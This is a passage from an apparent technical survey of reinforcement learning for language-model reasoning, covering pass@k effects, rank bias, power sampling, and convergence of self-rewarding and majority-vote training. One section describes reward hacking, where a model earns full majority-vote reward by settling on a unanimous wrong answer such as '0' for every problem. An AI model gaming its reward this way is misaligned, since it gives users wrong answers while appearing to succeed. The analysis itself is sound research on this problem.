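On Omni-MATH, training nearly tripled one-attempt accuracy but lost about 43 problems that the base model could solve within 256 attempts. The loss grew with training, but it did not occur in every case. After 150 steps, pass@256 on MATH500 was slightly above the base model's, and three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) ended with slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on both test sets. The final difference on MATH500 was only four problems.

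The base and trained models solved mostly the same problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, one of which the base model had missed.

Lucky guesses are a serious concern here because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, which left 18, and read the successful solutions to the hardest of these. The base model had solved seven of the hardest, and of the six they could judge clearly, five had at least one valid solution. Results followed the same pattern in programming, where guesses are very unlikely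 to pass a full set of tests.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of the trained models was already present in the base models. Their direct evidence is limited to two AIME problems, with 16 responses per model, where the trained model's responses were among the most predictable under the base model. Karan and Du saw the same pattern across MATH500, where the GRPO-trained model's responses cluster at the highest average log-probability under the base model. The training moved the model towards responses with high self-reward even though it never rewarded log-probability.

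Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. It still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k, so low variety alone does not explain the loss. They also tested a model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger system. Its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k, so pass@k can detect when training extends the range of problems a model can solve.

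The gains at k = 1 partly reflect how badly base models follow instructions. Yue and colleagues deliberately gave no worked examples in the prompt, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.5% on MATH500 in their tests, against 49.8% in Karan and Du's. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on its own base model, uses pass@k with many samples on hard problems because base models often make formatting errors.

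### Rare solutions get little reinforcement

GRPO computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. If one response out of 32 is correct, its advantage is about 5.6 and each wrong response gets about −0.18. If none is correct, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on training. When the model solves a question 1% of the time, 72% of groups of 32 responses contain no correct response, as do 92% of groups of 8.

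Training may do little to raise the probability of rare solutions, even when the model samples them. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) used GRPO to train a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, so lucky guesses don't count. The model trained on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. Its pass@1 through pass@16 rose considerably, but at large k, up to 512, its pass@k was lower than before training.

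To find out why, they ranked the correct proofs of the first 800 training theorems by their probability under the initial model and checked which ones had become more likely after training. Training usually raised the probability of the proofs that were already most likely, but almost never that of the least likely ones. They call this rank bias. The GRPO objective doesn't favour likely proofs, so they suspect the optimisation procedure causes the bias.

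Rank bias matters because each pass@k score depends mostly on problems the model solves about once in k attempts. Suppose training made every correct response 20% more likely. A problem the model solves half the time would gain 10 points at k = 1 and nothing at k = 512, while one it solves once in 512 attempts would gain almost nothing at k = 1 and 7 points at k = 512.

Their remedy reduces the reward for a correct proof by up to a quarter, depending on how likely the proof is compared with the others in its group. Wrong proofs still get zero. Without further training, the base model proved 7,707 of the 9,600 theorems in one pass through the data. With GRPO it proved 7,860, and with the new reward and a second update per batch it proved 8,065. In a larger run, pass@128 rose from 83.1% to 88.8% on 200 held-out theorems, but only from 49.2% to 50.6% on miniF2F, a standard test. A higher KL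 penalty alone prevented the loss at large k but brought no substantial gain.

Log-probability self-reward does the opposite of this remedy because it gives the highest reward to the most likely response. A self-rewarded GRPO run may therefore have rank bias in addition to the preference built into its reward.

Penalising wrong responses may matter more than reinforcing correct ones. *CoRPO* (2025) cites experiments in which penalties alone improved the whole pass@k curve, while reinforcing only correct responses reduced variety.

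### Can training extend a model's reach?

The best-known opposing result is ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu and co-authors on prolonged reinforcement learning. According to Tomihari and Sato, it shows that models trained this way can outperform their base models across a broad range of k. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) attribute the expansion beyond the base model to longer and carefully controlled runs. Length alone is unlikely to explain it, because pass@256 on Omni-MATH fell further with every 150 steps in Yue and colleagues' run.

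A model can also learn to solve new problems while the total number it can solve falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed the problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. During ordinary verified-reward training, the model became able to solve some of them, but it increasingly lost the ability to solve problems it could solve before. When updates used only groups in which all eight responses were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Such groups have no effect under the GRPO formula, so the experiment presumably computed advantages differently. If so, the model learned only what to avoid, which fits the result on negative signals. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also argues that sharpening suits easy questions, and that training should preserve the model's uncertainty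 on borderline ones.

Cai and colleagues use a teacher's solutions to address groups in which every sampled answer is wrong. In each of three rounds, they find the problems that the model solves rarely or never in 256 attempts, and fine-tune it on the teacher's solutions to 20 of them before running GRPO. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. Two of their three benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. The teacher's solutions are new information, so the result is only weak evidence about what a model can do by itself.

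*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which bears more directly on self-reward, argues that long solutions fail because their success rate is the product of the success rates of their steps. Practice on solvable problems improves the steps, and long solutions that were practically out of reach then become reachable.

A solution might have 50 steps, each with two options, where the model picks the correct one 80% of the time. The model then produces the whole solution with probability 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000, and pass@256 is about 0.4%. Raising the response probabilities to the fourth power and renormalizing makes each step 99.6% reliable and the whole solution 82% likely. This adds no outside information, and the correct solution was already the most likely response. Sharpening alone can therefore produce a large rise in pass@256. But if the model favours the wrong option at some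 step, choosing correctly only 40% of the time, the fourth power lowers its success rate at that step to 16%.

### Sharpening without training

Karan and Du asked how much of reinforcement learning's gain could come from sharpening alone. They compared their power sampler, which uses an exponent of 4 and no correctness signal, with GRPO models trained on the MATH training set. The table gives the accuracy of a single response.

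| Benchmark and model | Base | Low temperature | Power sampler | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.496 | 0.690 | 0.748 | 0.785 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.498 | 0.628 | 0.706 | 0.740 |
| MATH500, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.400 | 0.478 | 0.508 | 0.406 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.329 | 0.512 | 0.573 | 0.537 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.329 | 0.524 | 0.622 | 0.561 |
| HumanEval, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.213 | 0.585 | 0.732 | 0.134 |

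For the two Qwen models on MATH500, the sampler recovers about 86% of GRPO's gain, and low temperature alone recovers more than half. On HumanEval, the sampler beats GRPO, but the GRPO models were trained only on mathematics. The Phi-3.5-mini comparison is weak because GRPO barely improved that model on MATH500 and made it worse at programming. These results show that sharpening could account for most of GRPO's gain on MATH500, but not that GRPO works by sharpening.

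On MATH500, GRPO's pass@k levelled off as k grew, while the power sampler's stayed above the base model's until those two converged at high k. This comparison counts responses and ignores the sampler's extra computation. Sampling from the exact power distribution would lower pass@k on some problems. If the correct response has probability 0.10 and a single wrong one has 0.90, raising both to the fourth power and renormalizing cuts the correct response's probability to 0.00015 and pass@64 from 0.999 to about 0.01. Either few MATH500 problems are like this, or the sampler is far from matching the exact power distribution.

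Mittal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to compare sharpening with training on task reward in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. On mathematics, sharpening gave limited gains and was unstable, while adding task reward gave robust gains and stable learning. Karan and Du's sampler leaves the model unchanged, so the model can't drift as it can during training.

### Why training on verified answers can continue

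Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, explain how a model can keep improving by training on its own output when an outside verifier filters it. In each round the model answers n questions, the verifier discards the wrong answers, and the model is fine-tuned on the rest. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, one round would make the model always correct, because the remaining answers contain no errors. Real runs have limited data. A model that is right 30% of the time gets about 300 training examples from 1,000 questions, and a better model gets more.

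This feedback loop appears in their guarantee. If accuracy is x before a round, then with high probability it is afterwards at least

F(x) = 1 − γ − a/√(x − b).

Here γ is an upper limit on the share of questions where the model's chance of success is far below its average, and a and b shrink in proportion to 1/√n. They shrink at this rate because roughly n·x examples are accepted, and the fitting error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number.

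With γ = 0.05, a = 0.2 and b = 0.01, a model that starts at 30% accuracy is guaranteed an accuracy of at least 58%, 68% and 71% after one, two and three rounds, and the guarantee then stays at about 71%. If the starting accuracy is below about 6%, the guarantee shrinks with further rounds. Four times as many questions would halve a and b, which would raise the 71% ceiling to 84% and lower the 6% threshold to under 2%. Adding questions cannot raise the guarantee above 1 − γ, so the questions that the model can hardly ever solve still limit it.

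F is only a lower bound, but experiments broadly follow its shape. On the easier problems of DeepMind Mathematics, a set of school-level exercises, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 37.0% to 54.4% in three rounds, with gains of 9.0, 5.0 and 3.4 points. Qwen3-32B started at 97.9% and fell to 96.7%. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B fell from 27.5% to 23.5% with 600 questions per round but rose to 30.7% with 2,400, and to 32.9% when it could make up to 16 attempts at each question. Liu and colleagues measured only one-attempt accuracy, which is not enough to tell whether the models could solve anything new at large k.

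They also prove that ordering questions from easy to hard can beat a fixed mixture if difficulty rises in moderate steps and each round has enough questions. With Qwen3-8B, this ordering raised scores by up to 17 points on one kind of arithmetic exercise and lowered them by up to 7 on another.

The theory's predictions depend on the verifier. In the earlier example, a model gets a two-answer question right 30% of the time. If it learns to fit perfectly the responses that pass a correctness check, it will always be right, but if the filter is a majority vote, it will almost always end up giving only the wrong answer. Either filter accepts more responses in the next round, so under self-reward a rising acceptance rate is not evidence that the model is improving.

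## Where does repeated self-reward end up?

Liu and colleagues use the same verifier in every round of training. Under self-reward, the scorer changes along with the model, because each round's model scores the responses in the next. Such training repeatedly applies a map from one probability distribution to another. The map leaves some distributions, called fixed points, unchanged. Whether a model ever reaches a fixed point depends on whether nearby distributions move towards it or away from it.

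### Each round multiplies the exponent

Write π_t for the model after t rounds. Suppose that in every round the reward is the log-probability under the current model, and that the KL penalty also refers to the current model. The optimum under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β), so the next model is proportional to π_t · exp(log π_t/β), which gives

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y)^a / Σ π_t(z)^a, with a = 1 + 1/β.

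Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so after t rounds the model is the base model's power distribution with exponent a^t. With β = 1, the exponent doubles each round. The table tracks three responses with starting probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

| Rounds | Exponent | Leader | Runner-up | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.464 | 0.355 | 0.181 |
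| 2 | 4 | 0.575 | 0.337 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.732 | 0.251 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.894 | 0.106 | below 0.001 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.986 | 0.014 | below 0.001 |

The runner-up's probability rises slightly in the first round and then falls. With β = 1, a response's probability rises exactly when it exceeds the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. That sum starts at 0.345, just below the runner-up's 0.35, but after one round it is 0.374, which is above the runner-up's new probability.

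The logarithm of the odds between any two responses is multiplied by a each round, so a response that is only slightly likelier than another soon becomes much likelier. In an earlier example, it took an exponent of about 1,740 to separate the likeliest response from a million others that were each 1% less likely. With β = 1, eleven rounds are enough, since 2^11 is 2,048.

This speed comes from scoring with the current model. If the reward stays the base model's log-probability while the penalty follows the current model, the exponent grows linearly, as 1 + t/β. After five rounds with β = 1, the exponent is 6 and the most likely response has probability 0.66 instead of 0.99. The distribution still converges to the same limit, but more slowly. A penalty tied to the original base model can stop the exponent from growing without limit.

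### The fixed points and their stability

A distribution p is a fixed point of the map if p(y)^a/Z = p(y) for every response y, where Z is the sum of the a-th powers. For each y, either p(y) is zero or we can divide by p(y) to get p(y)^(a−1) = Z. Since Z is the same for every response, all responses with nonzero probability must be equally likely.

Conversely, if k responses have probability 1/k each, the distribution is a fixed point, because their a-th powers are equal and rescaling returns each to 1/k. The fixed points are therefore exactly the uniform distributions over nonempty sets of responses. With three responses there are seven: three that put all the probability on one response, three that split it evenly between two, and one that gives each response a third.

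We can see which fixed points are stable by tracking the ratio r of a response's probability to that of the most probable response. Each round replaces r with r^a.

- At a fixed point with two or more equally likely responses, a small disturbance makes one of them slightly likelier than another, so their ratio is just below 1. Repeated powers drive it to zero. The even split is unstable.
- At a fixed point with all the probability on one response, a small disturbance gives the others a little probability. Their ratios to the leader are far below 1, and repeated powers shrink them to zero. With β = 1, a rival with 1% of the leader's probability has 0.01% after one round. The point is stable.

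Starting probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 converge to an even split between the first two responses, but only because those two are exactly tied. With starting probabilities of 0.401, 0.399 and 0.2, the first response reaches about 0.99 after ten rounds.

### Why the starting leader wins

Raising positive numbers to a power keeps them in the same order, so the response that is most probable at the start stays most probable in every round, and its probability approaches 1 as the exponent grows. The map doesn't depend on whether a response is correct. If the most probable response in the table is correct, accuracy on that question rises from 0.40 to 0.99 in five rounds. If the runner-up is correct, accuracy rises from 0.35 to 0.355 and then falls to 0.01.

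Average accuracy across questions can still improve, as it did for the well-calibrated model in the first section, but after any number of rounds it cannot exceed the accuracy of always giving the answer the model favoured at the start.

Repeated self-reward ends up favoring a whole response rather than an answer. In the earlier example with answers A and B, the base model answers B 80% of the time, but after three rounds with β = 1, the model answers A 99% of the time.

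For real models, the likeliest response may also be useless, because very short text tends to have a higher log-probability. When Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models directly towards a power distribution over whole responses in *PowerFlow*, response length collapsed. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, average accuracy over six reasoning benchmarks fell to about zero, compared with 33.5% for the same training with a correction for length. This experiment used one moderate exponent rather than endless rounds, but repeated rounds pull towards the same response with ever larger exponents. When the reward was the average log-probability per token, accuracy rose at first, then fell as the model learned to pad its responses with repetitive tokens that are easy to predict.

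### The convergence theorem for majority-vote reward

Majority-vote reward avoids the problem of length, because it depends only on the answer. Its repeated use also ends at a single favourite, which is now the answer with the most votes, whatever the wording. Chen and colleagues prove this in Theorem F.1 under four assumptions:

- The number of possible answers is finite.
- The starting model gives every answer some probability, and one answer is likelier than all the others.
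- Each round finds the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, with the current model as the reference.
- Each vote uses at least two samples, tied winners share the reward equally, and training uses the average reward over all the groups that the model could draw.

Under these assumptions, the probability of the starting favourite tends to 1. The proof compares the favourite y* with any rival y′.

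1. The update multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is its average reward, the chance that the vote returns y. The logarithm of the odds of y* against y′ therefore grows by (r(y*) − r(y′))/β each round.
2. This growth is positive whenever y* is likelier than y′. Take any group in which y′ wins, and swap the vote counts of the two answers. Now y* wins in its place. If y′ had more votes than y*, the swapped group is also likelier to occur. In a group of three with two votes for the runner-up and one for the leader, the swap raises the probability by a factor of 0.40/0.35, or 1.14. Adding up all such groups gives r(y*) > r(y′).
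3. The growth can't fade away while the odds stay finite. If the odds never passed some limit, the model would stay in a closed region in which r(y*) − r(y′) is always positive. A continuous function on such a region has a smallest value, so the log-odds would grow by at least a fixed amount every round and pass any limit.

The answer with the largest starting share wins again, at a speed that depends on the size of the vote. A vote of three samples is slower than log-probability reward throughout, while a vote of unlimited samples is faster in the early rounds. The table gives that answer's share for starting shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 with β = 1.

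| Rounds | Log-probability reward | Vote of three samples | Vote of unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

At first, the leader wins a vote of three only 42% of the time and the runner-up wins 35%, so the first rounds change little. Near the end, the leader almost always wins, and each round cuts the others' share by a factor of about e. The log-probability reward is faster at that stage because it roughly squares their share each round.

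The theorem covers only average rewards, and Chen and colleagues state that it does not cover training on sampled rewards. In a real run, when two answers are nearly tied, luck in a few small groups can make the second-place answer win. The theorem also treats each question as if it had its own model. A neural network uses the same parameters for all questions, so training on one can change its answers to others.

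### An earlier collapse result

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had stated a similar result, which they call model collapse. They drop the KL penalty and give the model a separate adjustable score for every possible output. They claim in Proposition 1 that gradient ascent on the majority-vote reward raises the probability of the most likely answer to 1, and that if this answer is wrong, the model still gets full reward, which they call reward hacking.

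The proof shows that each gradient step raises the log-probability of the most likely answer. Because a log-probability can't exceed zero, the proof concludes that this one converges to zero, so the answer's probability converges to 1. This reasoning has two weaknesses.

The proof assumes that the most likely answer wins every sampled vote. This is nearly true when each vote uses many samples and one answer is clearly ahead, but with the starting probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the most likely answer loses more than half of all three-sample votes.

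The other weakness is that a rising sequence with an upper limit always converges, but it may converge to something below the limit. The values 0.9 − 0.5/t rise forever without passing 0.9. One can close this gap with a formula from the paper's own appendix. If the vote always returns the favourite, whose probability is P, then P grows at the rate

P² · [ (1 − P)² + the sum of the squares of the other probabilities ].

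This is zero only at P = 1, so the process can't stall earlier. The proposition therefore holds for a vote that always picks the favourite, which in effect requires unlimited samples. Chen and colleagues' theorem holds for votes of two or more samples and includes a KL penalty that follows the model, but it requires exact updates and average rewards.

Zhang and colleagues cite an extreme case of a hacked majority vote, in which a model answers "0" to every mathematics problem. Its samples all agree, so it earns full reward. Any unanimous answer to a question is a fixed point under majority-vote reward, and every such point earns the same full reward.

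They also link the proposition to their experiments with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where the majority-vote reward matched the truth less reliably during training than their own reward did. Even so, the vote-trained model scored 67.8% on MATH500, against 67.4% for GRPO with verified rewards and 63.6% for the untrained model. A measure of the variety in its solutions fell from 0.150 to 0.065, but it fell further with verified rewards, to 0.033, so a loss of variety doesn't show that a model has settled on wrong solutions.

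### A majority vote as a noisy grader

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study reinforcement learning with a grader that makes mistakes. Two numbers describe the grader. Its true positive rate is the share of correct responses that it rewards, and its false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it rewards. The difference between them is Youden's index:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate.

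A perfect grader has J = 1, one that guesses at random has J = 0, and one that rewards only wrong responses has J = −1.

They then derive how the probability p of a wrong response changes under GRPO. They treat training as a smooth flow, in which the steps are small and the groups are large enough to ignore chance. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, correct responses have a higher average advantage than wrong ones by J/σ. Converting the gradient step into a change in probability gives a factor of p²(1 − p)², so

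dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p² · (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p falls to 0. If J is negative, p rises to 1. If J is zero, p doesn't move on average.

A majority vote fits this model directly. Take a question with two possible answers and a group large enough for the vote to return the population majority. If the majority is right, every correct response gets a reward of 1 and every wrong one gets 0. The true positive rate is 1, the false positive rate is 0, and J = +1. If the majority is wrong, the two rates trade places and J = −1. In both cases σ equals √(p(1 − p)), so the equation becomes

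dp/dt = −η · (p(1 − p))^(3/2) if the majority is right, and +η · (p(1 − p))^(3/2) if it is wrong.

The two flows are symmetric, so a question that starts with 70% correct samples approaches 100% exactly as fast as one that starts with 30% approaches zero. Rad and colleagues solve the equation for a perfect grader. With time in units of 1/η, going from 70% to 90% takes about 3.6 units, and reaching 99% takes another 14.4. The share of wrong samples eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², much more slowly than with the exact KL-penalised updates above. A training run may therefore stop with many questions well short of their endpoints.

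At p = ½, neither answer has a majority and J averages zero. The power map has the same even split between two responses, and the split is unstable here too, because any lead produces a J that enlarges that lead.

Voting with fewer samples weakens the signal. If a vote is wrong with probability U, and the scored response is not one of the voters, J averages 1 − 2U. In the notation of the earlier formula for vote errors, this is (1 − 2B)(1 − 2V), where B is 1 if the population majority is wrong and V is the chance that a sampled vote differs from that majority. When 70% of samples are correct, J averages 0.57 for a vote of three and 0.98 for a vote of 33. When 30% are correct, the averages are −0.57 and −0.98. V is below ½ whenever one answer leads, so B alone determines the sign of the average, and more samples speed up the flow without changing its direction.

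This is a special case of the paper's main claim, that noise in the grader changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, provided J stays positive. With self-reward, J can be positive on some questions and negative on others. If a grader flips each reward at random 20% of the time, J is 0.6 on every question, and accuracy on every question still moves towards 100%, only more slowly. If a majority vote is wrong on 20% of the questions, the overall error rate is the same, but J is +1 on 80% of the questions and −1 on the rest. Accuracy then ends at 80%, and more training can't raise it, because the errors fall on the same questions every time.

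Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming problems with an artificially corrupted grader. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the equation predicts. This is good evidence for the boundary at J = 0. The corruption was random, though, so the experiment doesn't test errors that a model makes consistently on particular questions.

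The flow model also predicts how probability shifts among several correct solutions. Suppose that two solutions make up 60% and 40% of the correct responses. Under plain GRPO steps, a solution's share grows if it exceeds the sum of the squared shares, here 0.52, so the more common solution takes over even when the grader is perfect. Exact updates with a KL penalty relative to the current model instead multiply both probabilities by the same factor, which leaves the ratio at 60 to 40. Depending on the update rule, a model trained on votes can therefore settle on one answer while keeping several wordings of it, or settle on one wording as well.

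### Guarantees for iterative self-rewarding

The results so far assume exact updates. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes what repeated training achieves with a limited number of samples. In each of T rounds, the algorithm draws n pairs of responses from the current model, rewards each response with its log-probability under that model, and fits the next model with the same kind of regression as RLHF-Sharpening. With exact updates, this procedure is the iterated power map.

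The paper tracks what it calls the policy condition number, κ_t, which is the coverage coefficient of the current model: the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's likeliest response. Its main guarantee, Theorem 5.3, concerns y_T*(x), the final model's own likeliest response to prompt x. Up to constants and logarithms, the share of prompts on which the final model gives this response a probability of at most 1 − δ is no larger than

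(1/(γ·δ·√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(n·c))^((T−1)/2) ].

The theorem makes three main assumptions. The model class contains the optimal solution (realizability). On every prompt and in every round, the most likely response has probability at least c, and its log-probability exceeds that of the next most likely response by at least γ.

The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the samples per round halves it, but it can still be large. With γ = 0.13 (the gap between 0.40 and 0.35), δ = 0.1 and c = 0.1, getting the first term down to 5% takes about 22 million pairs per round, ignoring constants and logarithms.

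*Why Self-Rewarding Works* emphasizes the second term in the brackets, the only one that contains κ_0. This term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The paper interprets this as self-correction, in which a poor starting model stops mattering after a few rounds. If κ_0 is 10,000, c is 0.1 and n is 10,000, the first term is 3.2. The second is 100 for one round, 17.5 for two, 3.1 for three and 0.1 for five.

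But these values can't occur together. By definition, c also covers the starting model, so with c = 0.1 the starting model gives its most likely response a probability of at least 0.1 on every prompt. The reciprocal of that probability is then at most 10, and so is its average, κ_0. In general κ_0 can't exceed 1/c, so the second term can't exceed the first even when T = 1, and more rounds improve the bound by a factor of two at most. If c covered only the later rounds, the exponential decay would be meaningful, but the theorem would then assume its own conclusion, that training makes the model confident.

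The starting model still matters, through c and γ. Under exact updates, the probability of the most likely response and its lead over the second most likely both grow every round, so both are smallest at the start. A single prompt where the top two responses are almost equally likely is enough to make γ tiny and the bound useless.

The theorem also requires a KL weight β of at most about 1/√n. (The paper uses β in two opposite senses, and this one fits its proof.) With n = 10,000, β is at most about 0.01, and the exponent for one round is at least 101. One exact round at that strength raises the leader's probability from 0.40 to above 0.99999. In this regime, a single round does nearly all the sharpening, and the remaining error comes from having too few samples.

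Realizability becomes harder to satisfy with each round. The paper also applies its result to the linear softmax models described earlier, where raising the probabilities to the power a multiplies the parameters θ by a. After t exact rounds, θ is a^t times its starting value, but the model class only includes θ up to a fixed length B. With β = 1, a B 1,000 times the starting length is enough for nine rounds.

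The most important limitation is how success is measured. Huang and colleagues require the final model to give the base model's likeliest response, whereas Theorem 5.3 requires only that the final model be confident in its own response. A model that returns the same sentence for every prompt meets that standard perfectly. The paper's lower bound for a single round uses the same standard and is stated for any algorithm, but an algorithm that always returned such a model would never fail. The lower bound makes sense only if the target is the base model's likeliest response, as in the theorem of Huang and colleagues.

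Under exact updates, the two targets are the same because the response that starts out most likely always stays most likely. With sampling errors they can differ, and Theorem 5.3 does not bound how often. Neither the theorem nor its assumptions involve correctness, so if the final model's most likely response to a question is wrong, meeting the guarantee means giving that response a probability above 1 − δ.

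*Why Self-Rewarding Works* has no experiments. As support, it cites studies by other groups in which self-rewarded models improved quickly in the first rounds and then levelled off, a pattern it attributes to the exponentially fading influence of the starting model. The power map predicts the same pattern, but because the gains end once the starting model's most probable answer to each question holds nearly all the probability. One could test the two explanations by estimating the accuracy of the base model's most probable answers before training and comparing it with the level at which the scores flatten.

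## Which answer does a question settle on, and can it be predicted?

Chen and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes average rewards. A real training run draws one small group per step, so a few lucky groups early on could make the runner-up the final answer. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) calculate how often this happens and test the calculation on language models.

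### One training step

In their model, each possible answer a has a score z_a, and its probability is exp(z_a) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all answers. The difference between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. Probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35 mean a gap of ln(0.40/0.35), or 0.13. Each training step works as follows:

1. Sample G answers and count the votes N_a for each.
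2. Find the answer L with the most votes, breaking ties at random, and let f be its share of the group.
3. Add η·ξ_a to each answer's score, where η is the step size, ξ_a is (N_a/G)·(1 − f) for the winner L, and ξ_a is −(N_a/G)·f for every other answer.

If eight samples split 4, 3 and 1, the three values of ξ are 0.25, −0.19 and −0.06. With η = 0.02, the gap between the top two answers widens by about 0.009. Had their votes been the other way round, it would have narrowed by the same amount. A unanimous group changes nothing, because every response earns the average reward. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation only rescales each update by a positive factor.)

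A question locks in when one answer's probability first reaches 0.95. Hwang and colleagues want the chance that this answer is the runner-up.

### The lock-in law

When the leading answers are nearly tied, the vote on average widens the gap between them at a rate proportional to its size, and chance moves the gap up or down at every step. If time t is the number of steps multiplied by η, one unit of time contains 1/η steps, and each shifts the gap randomly by an amount proportional to η. The typical size of the sum of these random shifts grows as the square root of their number, so the noise over one unit of time is proportional to η × √(1/η) = √η.

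The law follows from comparing this noise with the starting gap, ζ₀:

1. Without noise, the gap would grow by a factor of exp(I(t)) by time t, where I(t) is the accumulated growth rate.
2. A random shift at time t grows only from then on. Relative to the starting gap, it counts for exp(−I(t)) of its size, so early shifts matter most.
3. Adding up the discounted shifts gives √η·σ̄·Y, where Y is a standard normal variable and σ̄² is the integral of v(t)·exp(−2I(t)) over time. Here v(t) is the variance of ξ₁ − ξ₂, the quantity that moves the gap.
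4. The runner-up wins if this total outweighs the starting gap:

P(runner-up wins) ≈ P( Y > ζ₀/(√η·σ̄) ).

By Theorem 1, the formula becomes exact as the step size shrinks, provided the starting gap shrinks with √η. A leader that starts one noise unit (√η·σ̄) ahead loses 16% of the time, and one that starts two units ahead loses 2.3%.

Hwang and colleagues illustrate the law with a ten-option question whose two most likely answers are close in probability. With G = 8 and η = 0.02, the runner-up wins in 30% of simulated runs, as the law predicts. That rate corresponds to a gap of about half a noise unit. In their calculations for groups of eight, σ̄ is mostly between 0.42 and 0.49, so the leader must have been only about 3% more likely than the runner-up. In 90% of the runs, the last change of leader came long before the typical run reached 0.95.

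The step size matters as much as the gap. The table gives the formula's results for starting probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 with groups of eight, for which σ̄ is about 0.46.

| Step size η | Chance that the runner-up wins |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2% |
| 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 30% |

As η approaches zero, the leader always wins, which is the noise-free endpoint.

If the model is well calibrated, the leading answer is right on 40% of such questions and the runner-up on 35%. If the runner-up wins 30% of the time, expected accuracy falls only from 40% to 38.5%. Chance therefore affects which questions the model gets right much more than how many.

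### Why trailing answers lose

The probability that any other answer wins tends to zero with the step size. Lemma B.1 gives the reason. If answer i is currently the most likely, its average update exceeds that of any other answer j by at least

c·p_i·p_j·( p_i^(G−2) − p_j^(G−2) ),

where p_i and p_j are their probabilities and c is a positive constant that depends on G. The proof swaps the vote counts of two answers, as in Chen and colleagues' theorem. Both leaders therefore pull away from the rest while they compete with each other. A trailing answer starts a fixed distance behind, and the noise that could help it shrinks with √η. In the example above, the third answer starts 0.34 behind the second, which is about five noise units at η = 0.02.

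Even a large group of answers makes no difference if each one trails the leaders. Hwang and colleagues simulated a question with two answers near 0.20 and six near 0.10. In 40,000 runs for each setting, none of the six won.

When several answers are almost tied for the lead, any of them can win. The law adds independent normal noise to each leader's score, and the highest total wins. For three leaders spaced half a noise unit apart, it predicts winning shares of 63%, 27% and 10%, which match the simulations to within half a percentage point.

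### Shared parameters shift the boundary

The calculation so far gives every answer its own independent score. In a neural network all the scores depend on the same parameters, so an update that lowers one answer's score also moves the others. A matrix K, the kernel, describes this. Its entry K_ab is the amount by which a unit push on answer b moves the score of answer a. The gap between leaders 1 and 2 then changes at each step by

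η·( ξ₁ − ξ₂ + Σ χ_a·ξ_a ),

where the sum runs over the trailing answers and η is now the learning rate times the kernel's scale along the gap. The weight χ_a measures how much raising answer a at the leaders' expense favours leader 1 over leader 2. Hwang and colleagues call the extra sum spillover.

When two answers tie for the lead, ξ₁ − ξ₂ averages zero, but the effect of spillover usually doesn't. Trailing answers tend to lose ground, so their average ξ_a is negative, and this pulls down the leader whose score moves more closely with theirs. Over one unit of time, the size of this pull doesn't depend on the step size η, while the noise is proportional to √η. Spillover therefore matters more relative to noise when steps are smaller.

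To account for spillover, Hwang and colleagues replace ζ₀ in the formula with ζ₀ + B, where B is the spillover summed over time with the same discount as the noise, and recompute σ̄ with the kernel. The odds are then even at a gap of about −B instead of zero.

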